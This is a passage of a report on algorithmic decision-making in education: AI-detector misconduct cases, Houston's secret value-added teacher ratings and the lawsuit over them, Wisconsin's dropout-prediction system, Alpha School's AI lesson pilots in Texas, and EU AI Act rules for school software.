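Disabled students may need adjustments to the misconduct procedure. A university could send questions in advance, accept written answers, allow more time or let a supporter attend. The student's existing support plan may cover only teaching and exams, so someone has to ask what the student needs for a hearing. These safeguards do not protect a student who has broken the rules. The OIA rejected a complaint from a student who had admitted in an oral examination that AI helped with their dissertation, because the university had explained its rules and weighed a suitable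 range of evidence.

### Why universities still want detectors

Universities have good reason to worry about cheating. Newsday reports that 73% of professors surveyed by the American Association of Colleges and Universities and Elon University had dealt with integrity problems involving AI. Dagens PS reports that in a survey by the association, 78% of 1,057 faculty members said cheating had increased since AI became widely available. Copyleaks, which sells text-analysis software, found that almost nine in ten students had used AI in academic work, but much of that use may have been permitted. None of these surveys measures how many essays AI wrote, the number required for the base-rate calculation.

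AI use is hard to prove even when a professor's suspicion is correct. A student can delete a chat history, retype the text and learn enough about it to answer a few questions. Some students also change their writing style to avoid false flags, which makes comparisons with earlier work less useful. Jim Samuel, an AI researcher at Rutgers University, told Newsday that it is usually hard to be certain enough that someone used AI. He also thinks it would be very counterproductive to let students conclude that they can use it to get top grades without being noticed.

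A fair investigation takes far more staff time than running a detector. At three hours each, investigating the 890 flagged essays in the first row of the base-rate table would take 2,670 hours, and the university would still miss 200 AI-written essays. Aformeziem would prefer universities to put the effort into staged submissions, oral defences and other assessments that let staff see how students work. Charles Knight, who commented on the article, replied that universities keep take-home essays because they are cheap, and that collecting notes and documentation does not work either. Aformeziem accepted the point about cost. A university that relies on cheap essays and cheap detectors leaves much of the remaining cost to the students it wrongly accuses, and Newby's family paid more than most families could.

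## Rating teachers in Houston and predicting dropouts in Wisconsin

In 2011, Houston's school district began rating teachers with secret software and using the ratings to decide whom to dismiss. Unlike Orion Newby's parents, who could run his essay through two other detectors, the teachers had no way to get a second result. In 2017 a federal judge allowed their legal challenge to go ahead, and the district settled. From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's education department estimated each middle-school student's chance of graduating from high school on time. Both systems were statistical models that predate chatbots. Neither is still in use, but Houston now ranks its teachers in a new way, and other school systems have started to predict dropouts.

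### How a value-added score works

A value-added model is meant to separate a teacher's contribution from what the students already knew. It predicts each student's score this year from earlier test results, compares the prediction with the actual score, and attributes the average difference to the teacher. Houston licensed such a model, the Educational Value-Added Assessment System (EVAAS), from the software company SAS.

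Here is a much simplified version for a class of five:

| Student | Expected score | Actual score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 57 | −3 |
| B | 70 | 69 | −1 |
| C | 50 | 44 | −6 |
| D | 80 | 81 | +1 |
| E | 65 | 59 | −6 |

The students scored 3 points below expectation on average. Some of that gap could be chance, especially in a small class. The standard error measures how much the average might vary by chance, and for these five differences it is about 1.38. EVAAS divided each teacher's score by its standard error to get a "Teacher Gain Index", as the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas explains in its *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017). Here the index is −3 ÷ 1.38, or about −2.2. Teachers with an index below −2 received the lowest of five ratings, "well below", and those with an index from −1 up to 1 were rated "no detectable difference".

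Suppose student E really scored 64 but someone typed 59. With the correct score, the average difference is −2, the standard error is 1.18 and the index is −1.7, so the teacher moves up a category. One typing error would matter less in a class of 25, but the real boundaries were just as sharp. The teachers' expert witness pointed out that −2.01 and −1.99 produced different ratings even though they do not differ meaningfully.

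Even a perfect calculation cannot show that the teacher caused the difference. A class may fall short because of a disruptive year or several long illnesses, which earlier test scores don't capture. Education Week (2017) reported that the Houston teachers also argued that the method put teachers of English learners or high-achieving students at risk of lower scores.

### From a score to a dismissal

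Student performance made up 50% of a Houston teacher's appraisal from 2012 to 2014 and 30% in 2014–15. In 2012 the district added low value-added results to its list of reasons for not renewing a contract. It also set a goal of keeping no more than 15% of teachers rated ineffective, as defined by their value-added scores. The school board monitored progress, and the district judged principals partly on whether the goal was met. Over three school years, 20.3%, 24.4% and 25.0% of the teachers rated ineffective left.

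The district maintained it never dismissed anyone on the scores alone. But it had sent four teachers letters saying the board accepted a recommendation to terminate them for lack of student progress or for insufficient growth "as reflected by value-added scores". The union identified 12 members whose permanent contracts had ended over low scores. All 12 resigned, retired or moved to other posts before any termination hearing, so no hearing officer examined their ratings.

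Classroom observations might have provided a check on wrong EVAAS scores, but the teachers alleged that the district made supervisors align their observation ratings with those scores. The district denied this, and the court did not resolve the dispute. If the allegation was true, a principal's judgment could look like independent support for a score that had influenced it.

### Why a secret calculation raised a due process claim

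The union and a group of teachers sued the district in 2014, in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District*. The US Constitution bars a state from taking someone's property without due process of law, and a teacher's right to keep their job during a contract counts as property. Before dismissing a teacher, a district must therefore explain its reasons in enough detail for the teacher to show any error.

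Judge Stephen Smith found that Houston's teachers could not check their scores. SAS treated its equations and software as trade secrets and withheld them even from the district. The district did not audit the scores, and it conceded that no teacher could reproduce one from the information available. The teachers' expert had far more access than any teacher and still failed to reproduce a score.

The district also would not promptly correct a score it knew was wrong. It told teachers that changing one teacher's data would mean paying SAS to rerun the analysis for the whole district, which could alter everyone else's results. The judge concluded that, because each score depended on the others, a teacher would need the data behind all of them to be sure her own was right.

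The judge relied on an earlier case in which the government dismissed two air traffic controllers over positive drug tests. The men could not have their samples retested because the samples no longer existed, and an appeals court overturned the dismissals. The judge thought the Houston teachers' argument was stronger in one respect, since a drug test looks for a physical substance, while experts disagree about whether value-added scores measure good teaching. He reasoned that if a public body cannot explain a score because its vendor keeps the method secret, it has to give up the policy that relies on the score, but he did not order SAS to reveal its secrets.

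The teachers lost on their three other claims:

- They argued that the scores had no rational connection to effective teaching. The judge replied that the Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools", and one of the teachers' own experts had accepted that the scores correlate with a teacher's effect on test results.
- They called the system too vague to tell them how to avoid dismissal. The judge held that a rule can be clear enough even if it is unfair or prone to error.
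- They said that aligning observation ratings with scores denied them equal protection. The judge could not see how this practice classified teachers at all.

So a district may judge teachers by a crude measure if the teachers can check that the district applied it correctly. The ruling was a preliminary one that denied the district's request to reject the due process claim without a trial. The district settled in October 2017, before a trial took place. It promised not to use value-added scores to terminate a teacher who cannot independently test or challenge the scores, according to the American Federation of Teachers' *Federal Suit Settlement*. It also agreed to pay $237,000 towards legal costs and to create a panel of staff and managers to advise on appraisals.

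### How Houston rates teachers now

Test results remained part of teachers' ratings after the settlement. Texas still requires a measure of student growth for each teacher and allows but does not require value-added models, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Update on Teacher Evaluations in Texas*. Houston had already let its SAS contract lapse in 2016. Its state-appointed board has since voted 8–0 for a new system covering about 11,000 teachers, although the largest teachers' union objected to linking ratings with pay, according to Houston Landing's *HISD board approves new teacher evaluation system ahead of pay-for-performance plan*.

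Houston ISD's (2025) rules for 2025–26 base 45% of a teacher's rating on classroom observation and 35% on student results. They are much more transparent than EVAAS. For example, one measure for mathematics teachers is the share of their students who made at least 60% of a year's expected growth by midyear. A teacher can calculate that share herself and ask for a review if the wrong students are on her roster.

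She cannot work out her points without knowing how other teachers did, because the district ranks her result against theirs. It then ranks teachers by overall rating and aims to place 40% of them below "Proficient I", the level it considers effective. If every teacher improved equally, about 40% would still fall below that level. Since the 2026–27 school year, these levels have helped determine salaries, which range from $70,000 to $101,000, according to Houston ISD's *HISD's New Pay-for-Performance Model, Explained*. The published rules remove the secrecy that troubled the judge, but each teacher's rating still depends on other teachers' data.

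### What a counsellor in Wisconsin saw

Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) was a model that predicted which students were at risk of dropping out. It scored students in grades 6 to 9 using data from the previous year. The data covered attendance, suspensions and expulsions, changes of school, and state test results, along with the student's school and characteristics such as race, gender and family income.

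School staff logged in to a state website and saw a score from 0 to 100 for each student. A 60 meant that about 60% of similar students in earlier years had graduated on time, according to the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards*. Each score had a margin of error, usually about 3 points, and a risk label based on a threshold of 78.5. A score of 74 was labelled high risk because even adding 3 points left it below the threshold. A 77 was moderate because its range, 74 to 80, included the threshold, and an 85 was low because its whole range was above it. Staff also saw separate risk levels for attendance, behaviour, mobility and test results, so a counsellor could tell that a student had missed more than 20 days of school.

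High-school counsellors mainly used the labels to decide which incoming ninth-graders to look at first. The department told schools to treat a score as a starting point for inquiry and to add more recent local information. Schools could set their own threshold or ignore the labels.

### Accurate ranking, uncertain benefit

Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, evaluated the system with the records of about 215,000 eighth-graders. Their figures imply roughly the following for every 1,000 students:

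| Label | Students | Graduated on time | Did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 110 | 77 | 33 |
| Moderate risk | 60 | 50 | 10 |
| Low risk | 830 | 805 | 25 |

Students labelled high risk were about ten times as likely as those labelled low risk not to graduate on time, so the labels were informative. In about 80% of random pairs of one graduate and one non-graduate, the graduate had the higher score. But most students labelled high risk still graduated on time. Such errors are tolerable if labelled students get a tutor, but much less so if the label mainly lowers their teachers' expectations.

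To test whether the label helped, the researchers used a regression discontinuity design, which compares people just above and just below a cutoff. A student whose score plus margin came to 78.4 was labeled high risk, while one at 78.6 was labeled moderate risk. Such students differ little apart from the label, so a jump in graduation rates at the cutoff would probably be due to the label and whatever help came with it.

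Among 1,888 students within a point of the cutoff, the high-risk label raised the chance of graduating on time by an estimated 4.8 percentage points (95% interval −2.0 to 11.6). An effect that size would be large, about the gap between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th, but the data are also compatible with no effect or a small harm. The comparison included only districts that logged in at least once a year, and it cannot show what happened to students far below the cutoff, who may have needed help most.

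One possible reason for the uncertain result is that the state gave schools predictions without specifying an intervention. It offered training and a guide to using the scores, but *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that it did not systematically collect data on how schools responded. A label that led to weekly tutoring in one school and a single conversation in another counted as the same intervention.

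### Could the state have used school-level information instead?

Perdomo and colleagues also asked whether Wisconsin needed individual scores. They trained one model on everything known about each student and another only on facts about the student's school and district, such as its size, budget and average test results. Each model then picked the 11% of 40,000 other students with the lowest predicted chance of graduating. The on-time graduation rate was 61% among students chosen with individual data and 68% among those chosen with school and district data alone.

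The second group is only slightly less at risk, mainly because Wisconsin's districts are heavily segregated by income. Five of its more than 500 high schools account for 10% of dropouts. The researchers conclude that the state could direct help just as well by school, using simpler data and without telling a child that her personal chance is 60%. It could then also fund measures that benefit a whole school, such as smaller classes. They caution against applying this conclusion to places with a different social geography, such as New York City.

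Their conclusion assumes that help raises the chance of graduating by the same number of percentage points for anyone who is not already almost certain to graduate. If so, students chosen individually and students chosen by school would benefit equally. But suppose that one in ten students who would otherwise not graduate do so with help. Among 1,000 students chosen individually, 390 would not graduate without help, and 39 of them would graduate with it. Among 1,000 chosen by school, help would enable 32 more to graduate. Choosing by school also misses struggling students in successful districts, although those schools tend to have more staff time for them. The evaluation makes a strong case that individual scores added little, but proving it would require knowing which students the help works for.

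### False alarms by race, and the state's reply

In April 2023 Todd Feathers published *False Alarm*, an investigation for the news site The Markup. It reported that DEWS wrongly labelled Black and Hispanic students high risk more often than White students, and that the labels might be making teachers see students of colour more negatively.

Perdomo and colleagues' findings appear at first to show the opposite. DEWS underestimated most students' chances of graduating, especially White students' chances. Among students whose actual chance of graduating was 80%, White students had scores of about 35 and others about 60. A school that helped the lowest-scoring students first would therefore reach these White students before the others, although both groups needed help equally.

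Both findings can be true, because there are two ways to count false alarms. The numbers in this example are invented:

| Per 1,000 students | Labelled high risk | Of these, graduated | All graduates | Share of labels that were wrong | Share of graduates wrongly labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 400 | 260 | 750 | 65% | 35% |
| White | 50 | 40 | 940 | 80% | 4% |

A dropout-risk label is more often wrong when it is given to a White student, but Black students who will graduate are far more likely than White students who will graduate to receive one. If the label brings extra help, the errors among labeled White students are the greater worry, since they can move White students ahead in the queue for that help. If it brings stigma, the greater worry is that many more Black students who will graduate have to bear it.

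The Markup overstated its findings when it said its investigation showed that the algorithms "don't work". The algorithms ranked students well, and the evaluation left open whether they raised graduation rates. But that uncertainty also weakens the state's case. US law allows a government to treat people differently by race only if this is narrowly tailored to a compelling purpose. In *Dropout Risk System Under Scrutiny After The Markup Report*, García Mathewson (2023) reports that a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union saw a potential violation if stigma came without a demonstrable benefit.

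The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction defended DEWS in May 2023, telling PBS Wisconsin that DEWS used the past to predict the future so that schools could change course. By September the department was considering changes and said it had known of concerns for some time. It withdrew the scores on 12 October. In its letter to districts, it called this a pause to explore tools that meet current needs, and mentioned neither race nor the evaluation. In August 2026 the department still said on its website that it was evaluating the system's future.

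Wisconsin's on-time graduation rate reached a record 92% in 2024–25, according to the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *New, certified student data available on DPI's WISEdash Public Portal*. Most of those graduates started high school in 2021, when counsellors still had DEWS scores, so the record is not evidence that schools manage better without the system.

### Trials with better results

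The best evidence in favour of early warning systems comes from randomised trials of the whole package, including staff who act on the warnings. A US trial randomly assigned 73 schools, with about 38,000 students, either to introduce such a system or not. THE Journal's *Study* (2017) reported that after a year the schools with the system had less chronic absence and fewer course failures, even though they had not used it to its full potential. Perdomo and colleagues describe the effect on absence as small and note that the trial found no effect on suspensions or on the share of students with low grades. A year was also too short to measure graduation.

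*Stabilising Learner Trajectories* (2025) also reports a promising trial in higher education. Some students with a predicted 31–40% chance of completing were randomly chosen to receive motivational contact, and significantly more of them stayed. The trial shows that contacting students can work, but it did not compare the model's selection with a tutor's or with a simple attendance rule, so it does not show that a model is needed to choose them.

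Governments are already using prediction systems without waiting for such comparisons. UNICEF's *Future ready and resilient* (2026) describes a national AI system in Malaysia that predicts dropout among 5 million students. UNICEF calls the system evidence-based, but UNICEF also helped develop it. *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) explains one technical advantage of large systems. A small district may have too few past students to train an accurate model, and pooling data across districts solves this.

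### When a prediction changes the data

A dropout prediction can affect whether a student drops out. Suppose a counsellor sees that a 13-year-old is rated high risk and warns his teachers. They watch him more closely and suspend him for something they would have overlooked in a classmate. The suspension goes into his record and raises his predicted risk, which seems to confirm the first prediction. If he then leaves school, his case becomes training data for later versions of the model, linking students like him with dropping out.

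Help can distort the data in the other direction. If a warning gets a student a tutor and he graduates, his record becomes evidence in the training data that students like him do well. The model may then give the next such student a better score, and that student may not get a tutor. Perdomo and colleagues call a successful warning a "self-negating prophecy" because it makes its own prediction wrong.

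In Wisconsin, the two routes worked at different speeds. A suspension could change a student's score the following year. Graduation results took much longer to affect scores because the department trained each model on the five latest groups of students whose outcomes it knew. The eighth-grade model for 2020–21 used students who had been in eighth grade between 2011–12 and 2015–16. DEWS had scored some of them, so its scores could have influenced the training data.

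Nobody has shown that this happened. Students told The Markup that they found the labels stigmatising, which makes a harmful effect plausible but does not prove that teachers treated them differently or that their records changed. If anything, the estimated effect on graduation suggests that the labels helped. The 73-school trial would probably have detected a large rise in suspensions, but not a change confined to a few labelled students. Without records of how schools responded, the state could not trace how the labels affected students' treatment, but it could have compared the next year's suspensions for students just above and below the cutoff.

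### What a teacher and a student could find out

The two systems gave the people they rated very different chances to object:

| | Houston teacher, 2011–15 | Wisconsin student, 2012–23 |
|---|---|---|
| Learn | Her rating, the students it was based on and an outline of the method | Staff could log in to see the score; the state's guide gives students no access |
| Contest | A hearing with witnesses, but no way to check the score | No procedure in the state's guide |
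| Have corrected | No prompt recalculation, even of a known error | Routine updates when new data arrived |

Houston's teachers had a formal right to a hearing, but the judge did not believe that a hearing officer could freely disregard the score, given the district's own targets. Wisconsin counsellors, by contrast, could without penalty ignore the label of a student they knew, but the student had no part in that decision. In The Markup's *We're Not Living a Predicted Life* (2023), a student who had attended schools on the north side of Milwaukee recalls being surprised that such an algorithm existed. The student would have preferred the state to use it to improve schools in high-risk areas, and Perdomo and colleagues propose something similar.

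The teachers also had a union with more than 6,100 members that could pay for a lawsuit, and they could sue over a dismissal. A risk label is harder to challenge because it doesn't by itself determine what happens to a student. Some students might even want to keep an incorrect label if it got them a tutor. The students with the best reason to complain were the 25 or so in every 1,000 whom DEWS labelled low risk and who then failed to graduate on time. Because of the label, they may have missed out on help that they never knew was available.

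## AI-led lessons in Texas public schools: who approved them

In 2026 three Texas school districts, including Houston, began piloting software from Alpha School, a chain of private schools. The software teaches children and chooses each child's next lesson. A year earlier, the elected State Board of Education had refused to let Alpha's leaders open a publicly funded school using the same technology, although the state's education commissioner supported it. The commissioner and his staff then helped companies connected to Alpha reach districts, which can adopt software without the board's approval.

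### What the software decides and what the guides do

Alpha opened in Austin in 2014. Its students spend the morning on laptops, studying mathematics, science, social studies and language for 30 minutes each and skills such as test taking for 20 minutes, according to Serfaty, Gaudino and Robertson (2026), in *‘What if I told you this school had no teachers?’* They spend the rest of the day in workshops on subjects such as financial literacy. Alpha hires "guides" instead of licensed teachers to motivate and coach the students, and pays the guides at least $100,000 a year, according to Axios' *AI-powered Alpha Schools to expand in North Texas* (2026).

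During the morning, the software selects exercises at the student's level and decides when the student has mastered a topic and can move on. A mathematics teacher makes the same kind of decision many times in a lesson, such as whether a wrong answer is a slip or a sign that the child has not understood fractions. The guides set goals with students, encourage them and step in when they need help. Alpha School's announcement of a new campus in Southlake (2026) describes these duties but does not mention whether a guide can see why the software chose a lesson, or replace it. If a guide can only encourage a child to finish the lesson, the guide is not a human in the loop for the choice of lesson.

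In 2023–24, about half a dozen families at Alpha's Brownsville campus complained about the teaching and about anxiety caused by AI-set targets, Serfaty and colleagues report. Jessica Lopez, who withdrew two daughters, wrote that children had only apps as teachers and worked punishing hours to keep up. Other Alpha parents praised the school for letting children work at their own pace and teaching them practical skills. Alpha has strongly denied reports that students fell behind or developed anxiety, but says its best evidence is in private records. Complaints from a few families cannot show how common such problems are.

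Students seem to have little direct contact with generative AI. The head guide at Alpha's Miami school told CBS News that students do not use ChatGPT or other language models, and that the AI works in the background, detecting when a student is stuck and supplying suitable material. Software could do this long before chatbots existed. But Alpha has used generative AI to write lessons. Texas Public Radio reported that the technology site 404 Media had found badly constructed AI-generated lesson plans and illogical multiple-choice questions. Alpha called 404 Media's report inaccurate and misleading.

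An adult can check a question written in advance before any child sees it, but can't do this for questions a chatbot writes live. If nobody checks, a child who gives a sensible answer to an illogical question may be marked wrong, and the software may then keep the child on a topic they already understand.

### How the software reached public schools

A charter school is publicly funded but run by an outside organisation, and in Texas the State Board of Education has the final say on new ones. Mike Morath, the commissioner who heads the Texas Education Agency, recommended Alpha's proposal, but the board rejected it by 10 votes to 3 on 27 June 2025. Members worried about screen time, the use of AI to teach and the large gains Alpha claimed. Officials elsewhere had similar doubts. By spring 2026 Alpha had applied to open charter schools in at least ten states, and only Arizona had agreed, according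 to The Texas Tribune (2026).

Emails that ProPublica and The Texas Tribune obtained through public information requests show that Morath toured an Alpha campus in Austin with the US education secretary in September 2025 and emailed Alpha's co-founder, MacKenzie Price, and her husband that week. He also contacted Studient, a connected company that uses the software with struggling students. He wanted to hear about that work and about arrangements in which an outside body runs a public school under contract. He later visited again with six agency leaders. His staff arranged the trip for the same day as a visit by Mike Miles, the superintendent Morath had appointed in Houston, and Morath offered to introduce Miles to an Alpha leader.

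By April 2026 an agency official was drafting a one-page explanation of the pilot for districts, according to Novaknown's *Texas Rejected Alpha’s Charter* (2026). State officials and Alpha's affiliates approached at least ten districts. Five confirmed that they had not pursued an agreement, and three launched pilots:

| District | Students | Use of the software |
|---|---|---|
| Houston | Those scoring above 60% in reading and mathematics at two elementary schools | Lessons for part of the morning |
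| Aldine, near Houston | About 300 middle-school students at four schools | Extra help in mathematics |
| Fort Davis, in West Texas | Those who need help, from kindergarten to grade 8 | Extra help in reading and mathematics |

The agency told ProPublica that it has no formal partnership with Alpha. It said it connected interested districts with the programme but left the decision to them. Leaders in Aldine and Fort Davis said they were excited about the pilots and that it was not unusual for the agency to recommend partners. Alpha's leaders gave no interviews and did not answer detailed questions. They had earlier told the board that teachers would still have a significant role and that screen time would stay within national recommendations.

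All three districts describe the software as supplemental, and none has adopted Alpha's full school day. Houston said its pilot "does not replace classroom teachers", according to a Houston Chronicle report quoted in *Still more HISD AI obsession*, a post on the local blog Off the Kuff. But the Houston students use the software in the morning and then rejoin their classmates, so they miss whatever the class does during that time. The software may add to a child's teaching or replace part of it, depending on what the child would otherwise have been doing.

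### Do Alpha's students learn twice as fast?

Alpha told CNN that its students "learn two times faster". According to the article *Alpha School* on Kris Yotam's wiki, the company based this claim on its own analysis of Measures of Academic Progress, a test by NWEA, and no outsider has reviewed the data. Schools give the test several times a year, and NWEA publishes the typical gain for students in the same grade with the same starting score, so "two times faster" means twice that gain.

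Suppose the typical gain is 8 points and Alpha's students gain 16. If the same children would have gained 13 points at another expensive private school, Alpha's method added 3 points, not 8. A comparison with the national figure can't show this because that figure comes mostly from children in ordinary schools. Alpha's tuition is at least $40,000 a year at most of its campuses, and leaders of the Miami school told CBS News that the model works best for self-motivated students who are comfortable working independently. Families may also leave if their children do badly, which would raise the average of those who stay.

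The results from less wealthy students are much weaker. An Alpha leader told Texas officials that 50% to 60% of students at Texas Preparatory School, an Austin charter school, were passing state exams after it adopted the software. The Texas Tribune found that the passing rate had risen only from 19% to 21%, while the share of students working at grade level had fallen from 10% to zero. At the Arizona charter school, Alpha had predicted that after a year 65% of students would be proficient in English and 60% in mathematics. The preliminary results were 28% and 10%.

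These figures contradict the company's claims and forecasts, but they do not show that the software harmed anyone. Texas Preparatory already faced closure over low scores and failed financial audits, so its results might have fallen further without Alpha. In Arizona, nobody has published an estimate of how the same students would have done elsewhere. Alpha's affiliates may have other useful data, because a Studient representative said in September 2025 that the programme had already served 1,500 public-school students in more than 50 districts (Community Impact, 2025).

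None of the three Texas districts had reported results by early October 2026, and the way they chose students will make any results hard to interpret. Houston's participants were already ahead of many classmates when they started, so they will probably still be ahead at the end. Houston could compare students just above and just below the 60% cutoff, as researchers did with Wisconsin's risk labels, but its two elementary schools probably have too few students near the cutoff for a precise answer. Fort Davis had only 127 students at its local schools at the end of the last school year, according to Marfa Public Radio's *Fort Davis ISD to consolidate into one campus under new leadership* (2026).

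Aldine has the best chance of learning whether the lessons work. If it could find 600 students who need help in mathematics, it could draw lots for the 300 places. The other 300 would need the same amount of extra mathematics from a tutor or an ordinary program, because otherwise the trial would partly measure the benefit of extra time. An evaluator whom Alpha does not pay would compare the groups' results on the state exam, counting everyone who started, including students who gave up. If earlier scores explain half of the variation in final scores, such a trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of about 0.16 standard deviations, enough to move an average student from the 50th to about the 56th percentile. Researchers have run controlled trials of other AI tutors, but a good result for one product is weak evidence that another works.

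### Who answers if a pilot fails?

The board's vote rejected a school but did not rule out every use of the software. Gustavo Reveles, a Democratic board member who opposed the charter, told ProPublica that the agency's help for Alpha suggested there may be ways around the board's concerns. There is still a reasonable argument for pilots. Officials who rejected Alpha's charter applications often objected that it had tested its model mainly on affluent children, and a small pilot in a public school could fill that gap. But that argument holds only if someone designs the pilots to produce evidence and districts hear about the evidence that already exists. The agency had compiled the poor results from Texas Preparatory and should explain whether it shared them with the districts it approached.

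Local leaders in Aldine and Fort Davis chose the software, so the districts must answer to families for how they use it and when they stop. The agency is responsible for its recommendation, and the company for its claims and for faults in the lessons. The board never voted on the pilot, so it cannot fairly be blamed for it.

The agency's reply that districts made the choice is much weaker for Houston, where the state replaced the superintendent and elected board in 2023. In such takeovers, the commissioner appoints both the superintendent and the board of managers, according to CBS News' *Gov.-elect Gina Hinojosa's education agenda could reshape state takeover*. Houston still has elected trustees, but they have no decision-making power. The commissioner's appointees therefore made the decision that the agency attributes to the district, and parents who object cannot vote them out.

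Parents also cannot read the agreement. Houston says the pilot costs it nothing, but it has asked the state's attorney general for permission to withhold the contract from reporters, according to Novaknown. The contract could show what Alpha receives in return, who controls the students' data and how the district can withdraw. The agency is resisting the release of more emails. Price has given more than $1.5 million to the campaigns of Greg Abbott, the governor who appointed Morath. The donations are a good reason to publish the records, though they do not prove that Alpha received favours.

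Voters have since had an indirect say. Gina Hinojosa, who opposed the use of Alpha's software in Houston, won the November 2026 election for governor. She intends to replace Morath, whose term ends on 10 January, and to return Houston's schools to local control, according to Texas Public Radio's *Why Gina Hinojosa wants to fire Texas Education Commissioner Mike Morath* (2026). But voters were also deciding about testing, school vouchers and much else, and they had no pilot results to judge. If a pilot fails after Morath leaves, his successor will have to explain why someone else introduced it. The agency should therefore share the commissioner's duty to explain, and it needs to keep a record of what it recommended and why.

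Alpha can also receive public money without any district's agreement. Most of its Texas private schools have joined the state's voucher programme, which helps families pay private tuition. The state comptroller's office runs the programme and checks that a school operates in Texas, is accredited, has been open for at least two years and gives annual standardised tests, but it does not check whether the teaching works.

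### What to settle before the first lesson

Districts usually put a new AI product through legal, privacy and security reviews, according to Education Week (2026). Those reviews can protect students' data, but a product can pass all of them and still teach badly. Before adopting software that chooses lessons, a school should also settle these points in writing:

- The purpose. "Personalised learning" is too vague to test. Aldine could name the mathematics skills it wants students to gain, the improvement it expects and what they will miss while using the software.
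- The evidence. The school should ask for results from students like its own, including disappointing results, and find out who collected them and how many students dropped out.
- Who may stop it. A teacher should be able to change a lesson or take a child off the software the same day. A named official should have the power to end the whole pilot, and should decide in advance which results would be bad enough to do so.
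- How parents are told. Texas law requires districts to disclose when students or parents are interacting with an AI system. Parents also need to know what the software decides, what data it collects, whom to ask for a change and whether their child can opt out. Houston first announced its work with Alpha in a statement shortly before the school year, which left families little time to ask.
- The date of review. This has to come before any decision to expand. Miles wants 25 of Houston's AI-focused "Future 2" schools in 2027–28 and 100 by July 2031, according to Off the Kuff's *Mike Miles wants to foist a bunch of AI on us*. The two pilot schools belong to that programme, so a review of Alpha's software would be most useful before the district chooses the next schools and what they will use.

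## Legal responsibility in the European Union and in England's exams

The districts in the Texas pilots could choose whether to put responsibilities in writing, but in the European Union the AI Act of 2024 assigns them by law. It distinguishes the provider, which develops an AI system or places it on the market, from the deployer, which uses it. A school that buys an essay grader is a deployer. The main duties for such software were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027. Until then, a student who doubts a mark given by AI has to rely mostly on older data protection law. England is outside the EU, and its rule for exams is simply that AI cannot be the only marker.

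### Which school tools are high-risk

The Act bans a few uses of AI and sets strict rules for those it classifies as high-risk. Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems* reproduces the current text of Annex III, which lists four such uses in education:

- deciding on admission or assigning students to institutions
- evaluating learning outcomes, including when the results steer a student's learning
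- assessing what level of education a student will receive or can access
- monitoring students for prohibited behaviour during tests

Software on this list is exempt from the strict rules if it only performs a narrow procedural task, improves finished human work, looks for patterns in past decisions or prepares for an assessment. These exceptions never apply to software that profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate aspects of a person such as performance or behaviour. The provider decides whether its own product qualifies. It must document its reasons before selling the product and register the product in an EU database.

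The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) and its web page *Education and vocational training* give examples:

| Tool | Commission's draft view |
|---|---|
| Grader that proposes marks for work counting towards a final result | High-risk |
| Progress reports that a teacher also uses for end-of-term grades | High-risk |
| Software that recommends special-education placements | High-risk |
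| Camera and keystroke monitoring during an exam | High-risk |
| Calculator that averages marks teachers have already given | Exempt as a narrow procedural task |
| Check for anomalies in a teacher's past grading, followed by human review | Exempt as pattern detection |
| Program that adjusts the difficulty of exercises | Not on the list |
| Plagiarism check on homework | Not on the list |

A provider cannot avoid the strict rules for high-risk AI by promising that a human will be involved. In its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), the European Commission explains that human involvement does not change what a system is for, so an AI grader that only proposes marks is still high-risk. But the Commission acknowledges that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

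### The ban on reading students' emotions

Since February 2025, the EU AI Act has banned AI that infers people's emotions in schools and workplaces. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Article 50*, the ban covers inferences from biometric data, such as faces or voices, and fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. A school cannot legally use a camera that rates how bored its students look, even if the teacher only wants to improve the lesson. Software that guesses a student's mood from a typed essay falls outside the ban because text is not biometric data.

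The Act makes exceptions for medical and safety reasons. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on banned practices interpret these exceptions narrowly, so a therapeutic device may qualify but general monitoring of stress does not. The same guidelines allow eye-tracking in online exams if the software checks only for signs of unauthorised material and does not infer emotions. Such software would still be on the high-risk list as a form of test monitoring.

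### What applies in December 2026

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July, changed several of the Act's dates and duties. For schools and their suppliers, the position is now this:

| Rule | Status |
|---|---|
| Ban on inferring emotions | Applies since 2 February 2025 |
| Support for staff's understanding of AI | Applies since 2 February 2025, weakened in July 2026 |
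| Chatbots must make clear that they are AI | Applies since 2 August 2026 |
| Duties for high-risk education systems | Postponed from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 |
| The same duties for older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

Since the July change, schools must take measures to support AI knowledge among their staff, but no longer have to ensure a sufficient level of it. They need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The chatbot rule does not require a school to tell a student that AI graded her essay, because she did not interact with the software herself.

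A student's right to an explanation of a decision based on high-risk AI has formally applied since August 2026, because the EU did not postpone that part of the Act. But the article that defines which systems are high-risk doesn't apply until December 2027, so a student who invoked the right today would probably have a weak case.

The 2030 date matters because many schools will already own their software. In general, the duties do not apply to a high-risk system that was on the market before December 2027 unless its design later changes significantly. Public authorities and their suppliers must comply by August 2030 even if the system has not changed. A private school could therefore keep using an unchanged grader indefinitely. It is unclear whether replacing the language model inside a grader would count as a significant change, although Hajizada and colleagues found that marks became less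 consistent when they used a newer model.

### A public school buys an essay grader

Suppose a public secondary school in Spain buys a newly released AI grader in January 2028 for history essays that count towards final grades. Before the sale, the provider must assess the risks, test the software and write technical documentation. It must also build in automatic record-keeping and supply instructions that state the grader's intended purpose, accuracy and known limitations. For education software, the provider checks its own compliance, and no outside inspector has to approve the product.

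The provider must also design the grader so that people can oversee it, override its marks and stay aware of automation bias, which the Act names explicitly. Awareness alone may not help much, since the Greek teachers distrusted AI grading and still did not raise its harsh marks enough.

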